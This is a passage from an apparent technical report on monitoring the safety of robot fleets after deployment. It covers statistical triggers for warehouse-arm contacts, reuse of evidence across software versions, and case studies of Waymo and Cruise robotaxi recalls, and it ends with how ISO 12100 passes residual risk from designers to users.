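Field data can disprove a badly wrong claim much faster. If the true rate were one contact per 1,000 hours, which the test could not rule out, about 20 contacts would occur in the first week.

### A trigger of six contacts a week

A single harmful contact already disables the arm involved. The manufacturer also needs a rule for the whole fleet, such as capping the speed of every arm when the weekly count of harmful contacts is too high for the claim to be credible. Denney and Pai suggest converting the target probability directly into a count, for example at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. For the arms, this would mean at most two contacts a week. But counts vary by chance, so a fleet that exactly meets its claim would still exceed two contacts in 32% of weeks.

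A threshold of six or more works better.

| True rate | Contacts expected per week | Weeks in which the trigger fires | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 2 | 1.7% | 60 weeks |
| Doubled | 4 | 21% | 4.7 weeks |
| Tripled | 6 | 55% | 1.8 weeks |

The team checks the count 52 times a year, and each check has a 1.7% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is therefore 1 − 0.983^52, or about 59%. Repeated checks inflate the error rate in the same way when a team compares two versions on a test bench.

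A sequential test can limit the chance of a false alarm over the fleet's whole life. The team keeps a score that starts at zero, adds 1.10 for each contact, and subtracts 4 for each week of operation. The score is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the record is under a tripled contact rate than under the claimed rate. The trigger fires if the score reaches 3, which is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. If the claim is true, the chance that the trigger ever fires is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

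This test has a serious weakness in service. After six months at the claimed rate, the score will have fallen to about −47. If wear or an update then triples the rate, the score needs about 19 weeks to climb back to 3. A long safe record thus delays the response to a new danger. To avoid this, the team can use a score that never falls below zero:

1. At the end of each week, add the number of contacts to the score.
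2. Subtract 4, the midpoint between the claimed and the tripled rate.
3. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
4. If the score reaches 3, cap the speed of every arm and investigate.

This version gives a false alarm about once in 175 weeks and detects a tripled rate in 2.1 weeks on average. Raising the simple weekly threshold from six to seven would make false alarms about as rare, but detection would take 2.5 weeks. The lifetime limit of 5% no longer holds, so the team has to accept an occasional false alarm to get a quick response.

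Like alarms, contacts may cluster on one arm. If a loose mount on that arm causes four contacts, the weekly count is little evidence about the other 199 arms, so the first step in any investigation is to check which arms were involved.

### Starting again every month

If the manufacturer updates the policy monthly, each version accumulates about 86,000 hours. With no contacts, that would support a rate of about one contact per 29,000 hours, comfortably better than the claim. With up to three contacts, it would still support one per 10,000 hours.

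A version that only just meets the claimed rate would have about nine contacts in the month, so the data could not confirm the claim. The true rate has to be about a quarter of the claimed one for a better than 80% chance of confirmation within the month. The confirmation also arrives just as the version goes out of use.

Claims about rarer harms are much harder to support. To support a claim of at most one serious injury per million hours, this fleet would have to run a single software version for three million hours without a serious injury, which would take nearly three years. Under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. A manufacturer that follows this rule and updates monthly cannot confirm such a claim from field data.

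### Carrying evidence to a new version

Counting all the operating hours from before a change would overstate the evidence, but discarding them would waste information. For autonomous vehicles, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose counting them in part. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) had earlier applied to road testing.

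Ordinary Bayesian methods start from a prior, a full description of how likely each failure rate is before the data arrive. Few assessors can justify one in detail. The conservative method asks them only for a few beliefs that they can defend, and works with every prior that fits those beliefs. In the paper's example, a car has driven through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer:

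1. The assessors are 80% confident that the car fails in at most one of 10,000 driving scenarios, in either season.
2. They are 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Weather and traffic data support this, since hazardous scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%.
3. They update every prior that fits these beliefs with the failure-free scenarios from both seasons.
4. They report the lowest confidence that any of those priors gives for the claim that the car fails in at most one of 1,000 summer scenarios.

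With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, as much as adding about 120 failure-free summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't show whether summer is no worse than winter.

That ratio depends on the chosen beliefs, so the manufacturer can't simply count an eighth of the arms' old hours. The example also kept the software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites earlier methods that cover a changed system, assuming it has improved.

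Justifying that assumption is the hard part for the arm, because a promotion gate doesn't last long enough to compare contact rates. The manufacturer has to argue instead from what the update could have changed, which differs between kinds of evidence.

| Evidence from version 12 | Use in the case for version 13 |
|---|---|
| Brake and light-curtain tests | Full, while the parts, firmware and speed limits stay the same |
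| How often packers reach into the totes | Full, unless the new version moves in a way that changes their habits |
| Hours without harmful contact | Discounted, if there are specific reasons to think the new version is no worse |
| Success on items that the retraining targeted | None, until the team tests them again |
| A harmful contact with no known cause | Full, as a warning |

The last row is deliberately asymmetric because nobody can know whether an update removed the cause of an unexplained contact without first finding that cause.

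Salako and Muhammad also describe confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues that suits a staged release. The company starts with a small fleet and uses that fleet's safe operation to support a prediction for a limited period ahead, rather than a claim about the lifetime failure rate. As safe operation accumulates, the prediction becomes stronger and the company can accept more exposure.

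### What the logs leave out

These calculations assume that every contact was recorded. If packers and sensors together record only 40% of contacts and the true rate triples, the team will see 2.4 contacts a week instead of six, and the trigger will fire in fewer than 4% of weeks instead of 55%. Near misses that leave no mark are even more likely to go unrecorded, since only a packer may have noticed them. A change in reporting can also look like a change in risk. If a site introduces a simple reporting form, its count may rise even if nothing else has changed.

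Storage rules cause another gap. Video takes a lot of space, so a company may keep only the minute around each alarm. Its logs will then contain correct and false alarms but no missed failures. By contrast, Salako and Muhammad point to a US field trial of warning systems in connected cars that recorded vehicle data ten times a second, with video, which let analysts identify missed alerts as well as false ones. A warehouse operator can get much of the same benefit by keeping a random sample of ordinary picks. If a monitor misses 100 failures among 197,000 unflagged picks a day, a reviewer who checks 2,000 of those picks at random will find about one of the failures.

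Human rescues are harder to correct for because they change what happens next. When a remote operator stops an arm near a packer's hand, the log shows a safe outcome, and nobody knows whether the arm would have stopped by itself. Salako and Muhammad similarly point out that a safe result after a monitor brakes a car doesn't show that the braking was necessary. An analyst has to use data recorded before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log which records failures without their type can lead to "dangerously optimistic" claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A missed danger and a needless stop both count as monitor failures, but they have very different consequences.

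Performance figures that include human help can hide a weak policy. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates above 95% for the whole Sirius-Fleet system, including the people who took over when an alarm sounded. The software also relaxes its alarm thresholds on tasks that the robot does well, so a fall in the number of takeovers may reflect a better policy, a less sensitive alarm, or both.

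Finally, easy sites can dominate the fleet's average. Suppose 160 of the 200 arms work at quiet benches, with one harmful contact per 40,000 hours, and 40 work at crowded benches, with one per 2,500 hours. The quiet benches contribute 0.4 contacts a week and the crowded ones 1.6, for a total of two. The fleet as a whole meets the claimed rate exactly, but packers at the crowded benches face four times that rate. If the manufacturer installs another 200 arms at quiet benches, the fleet's rate improves to one per 16,000 hours, though no arm has become safer. The safety case should state a separate claim for each kind of site.

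### When the same data train the policy

Companies want fleet data mainly because they make robots better. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the US company Physical Intelligence does this. Its method, RECAP, works in rounds:

1. Robots attempt a task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. Experts sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
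3. Software uses these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than a set standard. It always marks the experts' corrections as better.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on all the data with these marks, and then run it with the instruction to choose better actions.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Robots made espresso for 13 hours without a break and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

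Companies that use Physical Intelligence's models report gains too. The laundry-robot company Weave reports that including its data in the model's early training cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, as in Weave's figures, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. When people intervene at Ultra, they correct live orders and also produce training data for the next model. *Learning while Deploying*, from the robot maker AgiBot, describes a similar loop in which one shared policy is trained on data from a whole fleet and then redeployed to it.

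These results are a strong argument against freezing a policy for years, but the gains are in speed, success and autonomy, and none of the figures measures contact with people. RECAP's reward subtracts a point for every step and a large penalty for failure, but has no term for how hard the robot presses or how close it comes to someone. A packing arm trained this way could learn to move faster past people's hands unless a separate limit prevents it. Marking every correction as good carries a related risk. If a remote operator saves time by swinging the arm over the walkway, the next version may learn to do the same. Amin and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk when they note that marking corrections this way assumes experts always correct well.

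Retraining also affects what engineers can conclude from the data. Suppose version 12 has three harmful contacts, and engineers use the recordings to train version 13. If they replay those three situations and version 13 handles them well, they have shown only that it learned its examples. To test whether it handles similar situations, they need recordings that they didn't use for training or for choosing between candidates, preferably by holding out whole sites or weeks.

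Data that a fleet gathers after engineers have fixed the weights can't have influenced those weights, so a month of service with version 12, for example, gives clean evidence about version 12. The data from that month can help train version 13, but it doesn't count as a month of evidence about version 13. To carry some of that evidence over, the team has to argue from separate tests that version 13 is no worse.

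RECAP complicates that case in one respect, because each round restarts from the original pre-trained weights instead of the latest version. Amin and colleagues chose this because they found that it helps prevent drift, which is useful against the small losses that can build up over many updates. But it also makes version 13 more than a light revision of version 12, so its relation to version 12 is a poor reason to trust it.

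Customers will soon face this problem too. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets them upload data, adapt a model and run it on their own robots. A warehouse running its own version of the policy on five arms would gather only about 2,200 hours of operation a month, too few to show even that harmful contacts occur no more than once per 1,000 hours.

### What Waymo's average can support

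No robot fleet has a fuller public safety record than Waymo's robotaxis. According to Waymo's published data, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of roads and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
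|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 95% reduction corresponds to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Although three is a small count, chance alone can't explain the gap, because the upper limit for that count, at 95% confidence, is still below eight.

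Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes compared with human drivers doesn't depend on its correction for unreported crashes. Many human drivers never report minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo's claim that "at least 841 people" avoided injury is less certain, because it subtracts a count of Waymo's injury crashes from an estimate of how many human drivers would have had, and assumes one injured person per crash.

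The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, independently reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its researchers reviewed 736 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that only 22% would have reached the police if a human had been driving. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company had disclosed its mileage.

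Some critics argue that Waymo's comparison with human drivers sets new cars full of sensors against old cars and distracted drivers, and so mostly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this, because it used recent human-driven models for comparison and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. Infobae also reports Koopman's objection that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. David Harkey, who heads the IIHS, thinks current data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

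The record supports the conclusion that, on surface streets in these cities, Waymo's service has so far had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver. The evidence weakens quickly for narrower claims. In the Atlanta area, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its table gives as a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate as high as one per 2.9 million miles, which is worse than the human benchmark of about one per 4.5 million. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

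The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another were only 48% below it, and they made up nearly half of Waymo's total. (The figures include crashes in which someone else hit the Waymo.)

Most of Waymo's figures also pool every software release since 2020, because smaller groups would give less certain results. If a new release doubled the injury crash rate during its first five million miles, it would add three or four crashes to a total of about 183, and the published reduction would still round to 82%. Waymo treats the comparison as a check after the fact and approves each release through separate tests and a safety case.

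### Why an average does not settle a rare situation

Suppose a hazard, such as an unusual layout of traffic cones, comes up once in a million miles. Waymo's cars would have met it about 271 times. Even if they had handled it correctly every time, by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as one in 90. A single release gives much weaker evidence. The fleet added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so cars running a release for one month would meet the hazard about 17 times. Even with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in six.

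A company may not know how often its cars meet a hazard, because it can't count encounters with a hazard it hasn't recognized. If it relies on crash reports alone, it will also miss the times a car behaved dangerously but nothing was in the way.

Waymo has recalled its software over particular situations despite its low average, and has also restricted service. In May 2026 it paused freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction zones. Federal data showed no Waymo crash in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. The published comparison leaves out freeways, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

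## What the robotaxi record shows about triggers and fixes

Waymo's freeway pause is one of several public cases in which a company or an authority restricted or stopped a robotaxi fleet or changed its software. In most of these cases, outsiders can trace events from the first sign of trouble, through any restriction, the formal recall and the fix, to later evidence of whether the fix worked.

No other kind of robot has a record like that of robotaxis. A robotaxi company usually owns its cars and controls their software centrally, so it can change what the whole fleet does within a day. It must also report crashes and defects, and police officers and bus drivers see its cars' mistakes on the road. A maker of warehouse arms may have sold them to hundreds of customers, can't reach the ones that are offline, and may never hear of a failure that injured nobody. An arm can also park and apply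 its brakes almost anywhere, while a stopped car can become a hazard. Robotaxi software combines learned networks with hand-written rules, and a fault may come from the way the two interact.

The word "recall" can mislead, because it also covers a software update that the company has already sent to every car. When Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026, ABC13 Houston first reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) that the company was pulling them off the road, and later corrected the story.

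### Cruise and the missing part of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and came to a stop. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and then pulled the car over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

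Leaving the traffic lanes is a sensible fallback for a robotaxi after most collisions, but in this case the software moved the car without recognizing that a person was under it.

Cruise staff met officials the next day. California's DMV later said that the staff had shown it a video ending at the car's first stop, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video from the start. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had connection problems, and that nobody had described the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone. Later that year, Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports and, in a criminal settlement, admitted filing a false report.

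The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. Its main grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in every other city. In November it recalled the software of 950 cars, with an update that would keep a car stationary after a similar collision.

The dispute over the video probably made the response harsher. A regulator that doubts a company's account of a crash can't tell how far the fault extends, so it can't restrict the fleet in proportion to the fault.

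Nobody found out whether the fix worked in driverless service. Cruise's recall report estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles. By the rule of three, they would have needed 30 million miles without such a collision to support even the estimate of one per 10 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides.

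### When the cars stopped and stayed put

A power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there. A photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows one stopped in the road.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that the responses came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

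Asking for help at a broken signal is a cautious rule for one car, but it works badly when every car follows it at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 300 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits more than seven minutes, then reaches another dark signal a few blocks later. Tests of a single car would not reveal this problem. The same could happen in a warehouse where hundreds of robot arms park and call for help after a lighting failure.

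The car in the Cruise crash moved when it should have stayed still, and many cars in the power cut didn't move when they should have. A robotaxi therefore needs more than one exit state, and choosing between them depends on perception that may itself be faulty.

### A flooded road and a same-day restriction

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted its service the same day, so that its cars would no longer operate at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The report's chronology omits an earlier incident in San Antonio on 4 April, so the restriction was less prompt than the report alone suggests.

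Waymo's Safety Board, a panel of the company's own, decided on 24 April to conduct a recall, which covered 3,791 cars. Every one of them already had the restriction, which Waymo carried out through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, but the company was still developing the final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency accepted the restriction as an interim measure and required an amended report describing the permanent one. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

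The restriction took effect within hours and left the rest of the service running, as a restriction should while engineers look for a fix. But the cars still ran the faulty software, so the protection depended on the accuracy of Waymo's forecasts and maps.

### Closed freeway lanes, twice

The construction-zone recall of June 2026 had a longer history, which Waymo set out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

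1. On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a planned construction zone. On 19 April, five more cars did the same kind of thing.
2. On 20 April, the company's Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings about these events. It restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures and responded to them better.
3. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.
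4. On 8 June, the Safety Board decided to conduct a recall, which covered 3,871 cars.
5. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June.

A trigger that reacted to the first event might have prevented the next five. Waiting for more events makes sense when a fault might come from one worn part, but these cars shared their software, so a mistake by one suggested that the others could make it too. For the same reason, the seven events of 18 May are closer to one mistake made by seven cars than to seven independent observations.

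The condition for ending the first restriction also seems to have been too narrow. Waymo had dealt with closures it could learn about in advance, but the cars in the Bay Area then failed to recognize cones or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. The second condition was better because it required finding a root cause. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

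The next incidents began on 1 October, 98 days after freeway trips resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between then and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), the last three came three days after the company changed its operating domain to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. As with flooding, such a restriction works only where the company knows about the danger beforehand.

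California's DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the construction zones and a car that tried to get around a highway patrol vehicle slowing traffic. Waymo could still drive on city streets, whereas in 2023 the DMV had ended all of Cruise's driverless service in the state. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips across the country. On 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars, and it was still working on the remedy at the end of the month.

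The November recall involves largely the same behavior as the June one. In both cases cars entered closed freeway lanes, often beside workers, and Engadget calls the June issue similar. The cause may be different. Waymo blamed the earlier events on poor recognition and wrong priorities, but said only that the later ones arose in unusual circumstances. The November recall also covers more cars, including those with Waymo's sixth-generation system, while June's covered only the fifth. Public evidence does not show whether the June update left the same flaw in place or removed it and a different one appeared.

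The distinction matters less for a safety case than it does to the engineers. A claim that the cars stay out of closed freeway lanes failed in April and May, and again in October. The three months without a listed event in between meant little without a count of the closures the cars had encountered.

### Police signals, smoke and emergency scenes

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November 2026, covering the same 4,488 cars, after a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the car stopped when an officer signaled it to, then moved forward after passing traffic hid the officer and the intersection looked clear, and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The software had interpreted the officer's signal correctly but stopped applying it once the officer was out of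 sight.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about six months after the crash. No public account mentions a restriction in the meantime. A narrow restriction would have been hard to design, since officers can start directing traffic at any intersection. The company could still have told remote staff to take over in those situations, though remote help can run short in a city-wide emergency, as it did during the power cut.

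NHTSA was already paying attention to the subject before the recall. In July 2026 the agency sent a letter about robotaxis at emergency scenes, and AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to talks between NHTSA and Waymo about manual traffic control. In the same month Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall over smoke after a single event. A single event can be enough to show that a fault exists, although it provides little basis for estimating how often the fault occurs.

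A formal recall often comes after the fix. In an earlier case, Waymo vehicles had collided with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that it had updated the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, but it did not file the recall until May 2025. It had told NHTSA about nine further collisions of this type during their talks. The date of a recall is therefore a poor guide to when the danger began or ended, and someone who relies on recall notices for warnings will usually get them late.

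### School buses: a release that introduced a fault

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus but drove on too early. Waymo identified the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and this caused no trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led a car waiting at a school bus to treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. A test that measured only whether the predictions had improved could have missed this, so the promotion gate also needed a case in which the car had to stay stopped until the bus folded its arm away.

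| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to this fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports about a car in Atlanta |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such events and find the fault |
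| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district asks Waymo to stop operating at school bus hours |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

Fleet monitoring worked insofar as Waymo found the first event without a citation or complaint. But Waymo first installed the fix 44 days after that event, and took 56 days to reach every car. Its report lists no restriction during that time, although the company restricted its service on the day of the San Antonio flood the following spring. Waymo could have restricted service on streets with school bus stops during the hours when buses run, because school timetables are far more predictable than floods.

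Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, a little over eight hours each school day, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district had counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including one in which a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused the request (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

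Waymo had installed the fix on every car by the time of the request. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The company also cited its low rate of injury crashes, but the fault had caused no collisions, so that rate would be the same whether or not Waymo had fixed it.

The district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo announced its updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), though some may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. The district had recorded its 20th citation by 1 December. Atlanta's schools knew of six cases. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how its cars behave around stopped school buses.

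Two further incidents in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026, definitely came after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, took up the 12 January incident. Its investigators found that the car had sent a remote assistant a question about the school bus, and the assistant had wrongly answered "No". Changing how the car ranks its priorities can't correct a person's wrong answer. That would take better training for the assistants, a clearer question, or a rule that the car stays put unless two people agree.

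### What the November query establishes

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. According to the agency's summary, Waymo reported the remedy complete on 17 November 2025, and most of the incidents identified in the first investigation occurred after that date. The Straits Times reports that the query covers 2,895 cars (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

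This shows that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, or at least that people kept reporting it, but it doesn't establish that the fix failed. NHTSA hasn't yet assessed whether the fix was adequate or identified what caused the later incidents. They may have come from the original fault, a different software fault with the same visible effect, or mistakes by remote assistants. The query could end without further action or lead to another recall.

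Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that also doesn't show how well the fix worked, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and about 35 school weeks then passed before the query opened. If Waymo drove the same distance each week and the fix changed nothing, about 80% of the incidents over the whole period would have come after it. Even if the weekly number had fallen by 70%, more than half would still have come after it.

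Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly strong evidence of a change if police and schools still cite its cars as readily as before. In autumn 2025, Waymo received 12 citations for the fault in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November.

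Together, the two statements suggest that the November update was less effective than it first appeared. If incidents largely stopped in March along with the citations, most of the incidents after the update happened within about 14 school weeks. To outnumber the incidents from the nine weeks before the update, they must have occurred at a rate at least about 60% as high. The update would then have reduced the rate by at most about 40%, and later changes would account for most of the improvement. This inference assumes that citations kept pace with incidents, which nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can currently check.

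The record lacks a count of how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. With that count and the number of times a car drove on, for each software version, one could compare the August release directly with the fix. Waymo could produce both numbers, since its sensors record the encounters. A warehouse operator who receives a fix for an arm that sometimes moves while a packer is reaching in should ask how many times packers reached in, and how many of those times the arm moved, before and after the update.

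NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place, and whether its software keeps to speed limits in school zones.

### Restrictions, new software and the absence of rollbacks

The table compares the six recalls with the fullest records.

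| Recall | First event listed | Restriction | New software | Cars and recall date | Evidence on the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, dragging after a crash | 2 October 2023 | All driverless service ended by 26 October | Ready for the recall | 950, November 2023 | None, as driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 3,067, decided 2 December | Most reported incidents came later, and the query is open |
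| Waymo, flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day, by weather and place | Still in development at the recall | 3,791, decided 24 April | None published for a permanent fix |
| Waymo, freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits in April and again from 19 May | 16 to 29 June | 3,871, decided 8 June | Eleven events in closed lanes from 1 October |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 | Narrower domain on 6 November, then no freeways | Still in development in late November | 4,488, filed 19 November | None yet |
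| Waymo, police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November | 4,488, filed 19 November | None published |

Cruise disabled its driverless fleet. Waymo restricted operations in response to floods and freeway closures, and has either followed those restrictions with new software or plans to. It addressed problems with school buses and police signals through new software alone. None of the public accounts describes a rollback to an earlier version.

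Rollback would not have helped with most of these faults. Waymo's reports on floods and freeway construction list affected systems going back to March 2022, so the earlier versions apparently had the same weakness, but nobody had yet seen it cause trouble.

The school bus fault is the exception, because it appeared with one identifiable release. Returning to the previous version, or to the old method of prediction, might have ended the behavior some weeks sooner. However, the August release may have fixed other dangers, and the older version would have needed fresh checks. Waymo began installing a fix six days after deciding on it. Most of the delay came between the first event on 22 September and that decision on 30 October, and a rollback plan with a written trigger could have shortened this period. For example, the plan could have named the last version without the new predictions and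 required a decision within two days of a second confirmed event. By Waymo's dates, the first citation came three days after the first event.

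## Who holds the residual risk after release

Waymo develops its own software and runs its own cars, so there was little doubt which company had to deal with the school bus fault. A warehouse arm usually involves several companies, and "owning" its residual risk can mean accepting the risk that remains when the arm starts work, having to act if that risk grows, or paying if the arm hurts someone. These roles can fall to different parties. An operations director might accept the risk, a safety engineer at the manufacturer might have to cap the arm's speed, and an insurer might pay for a packer's broken fingers. A contract that makes the site operator "responsible for safety" does not settle who may accept the risk, who must stop the arm, or whether the operator can afford the damages.

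### How machinery designers pass risk on

ISO 12100 is the general standard on machinery safety (ISO, 2010). Designers who follow it estimate each risk from the severity and likelihood of harm, then reduce the risk in a fixed order. They first change the design, for example by rounding the gripper's edges or using weaker motors. They then add safeguards, such as the light curtain in front of the totes. They rely on warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. After each step, they estimate the risk again and check that the new measure hasn't created another hazard. A draft revision from ISO keeps this three-step method.

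The designer passes any risk it could not remove to the user, along with a description of it. The site operator then adds measures such as training, supervision and written procedures. For the warehouse arm, the robot maker might warn that the gripper can drop an item if its vacuum fails. The integrator fits a light curtain along the front of the bench. The left side has no curtain, so the integrator states in the handover file that nobody may work there, and the operator has to keep it clear.

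ISO 12100 sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain. Designers stop when they have achieved "adequate risk reduction", which includes lowering the risk as far as practicable and telling users what risk remains. The standard also doesn't specify who must accept that risk. The maker can therefore pass a warning to the integrator, who passes it to the operator, without anyone at the site deciding that the risk is worth taking.

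### How the US military assigns acceptance

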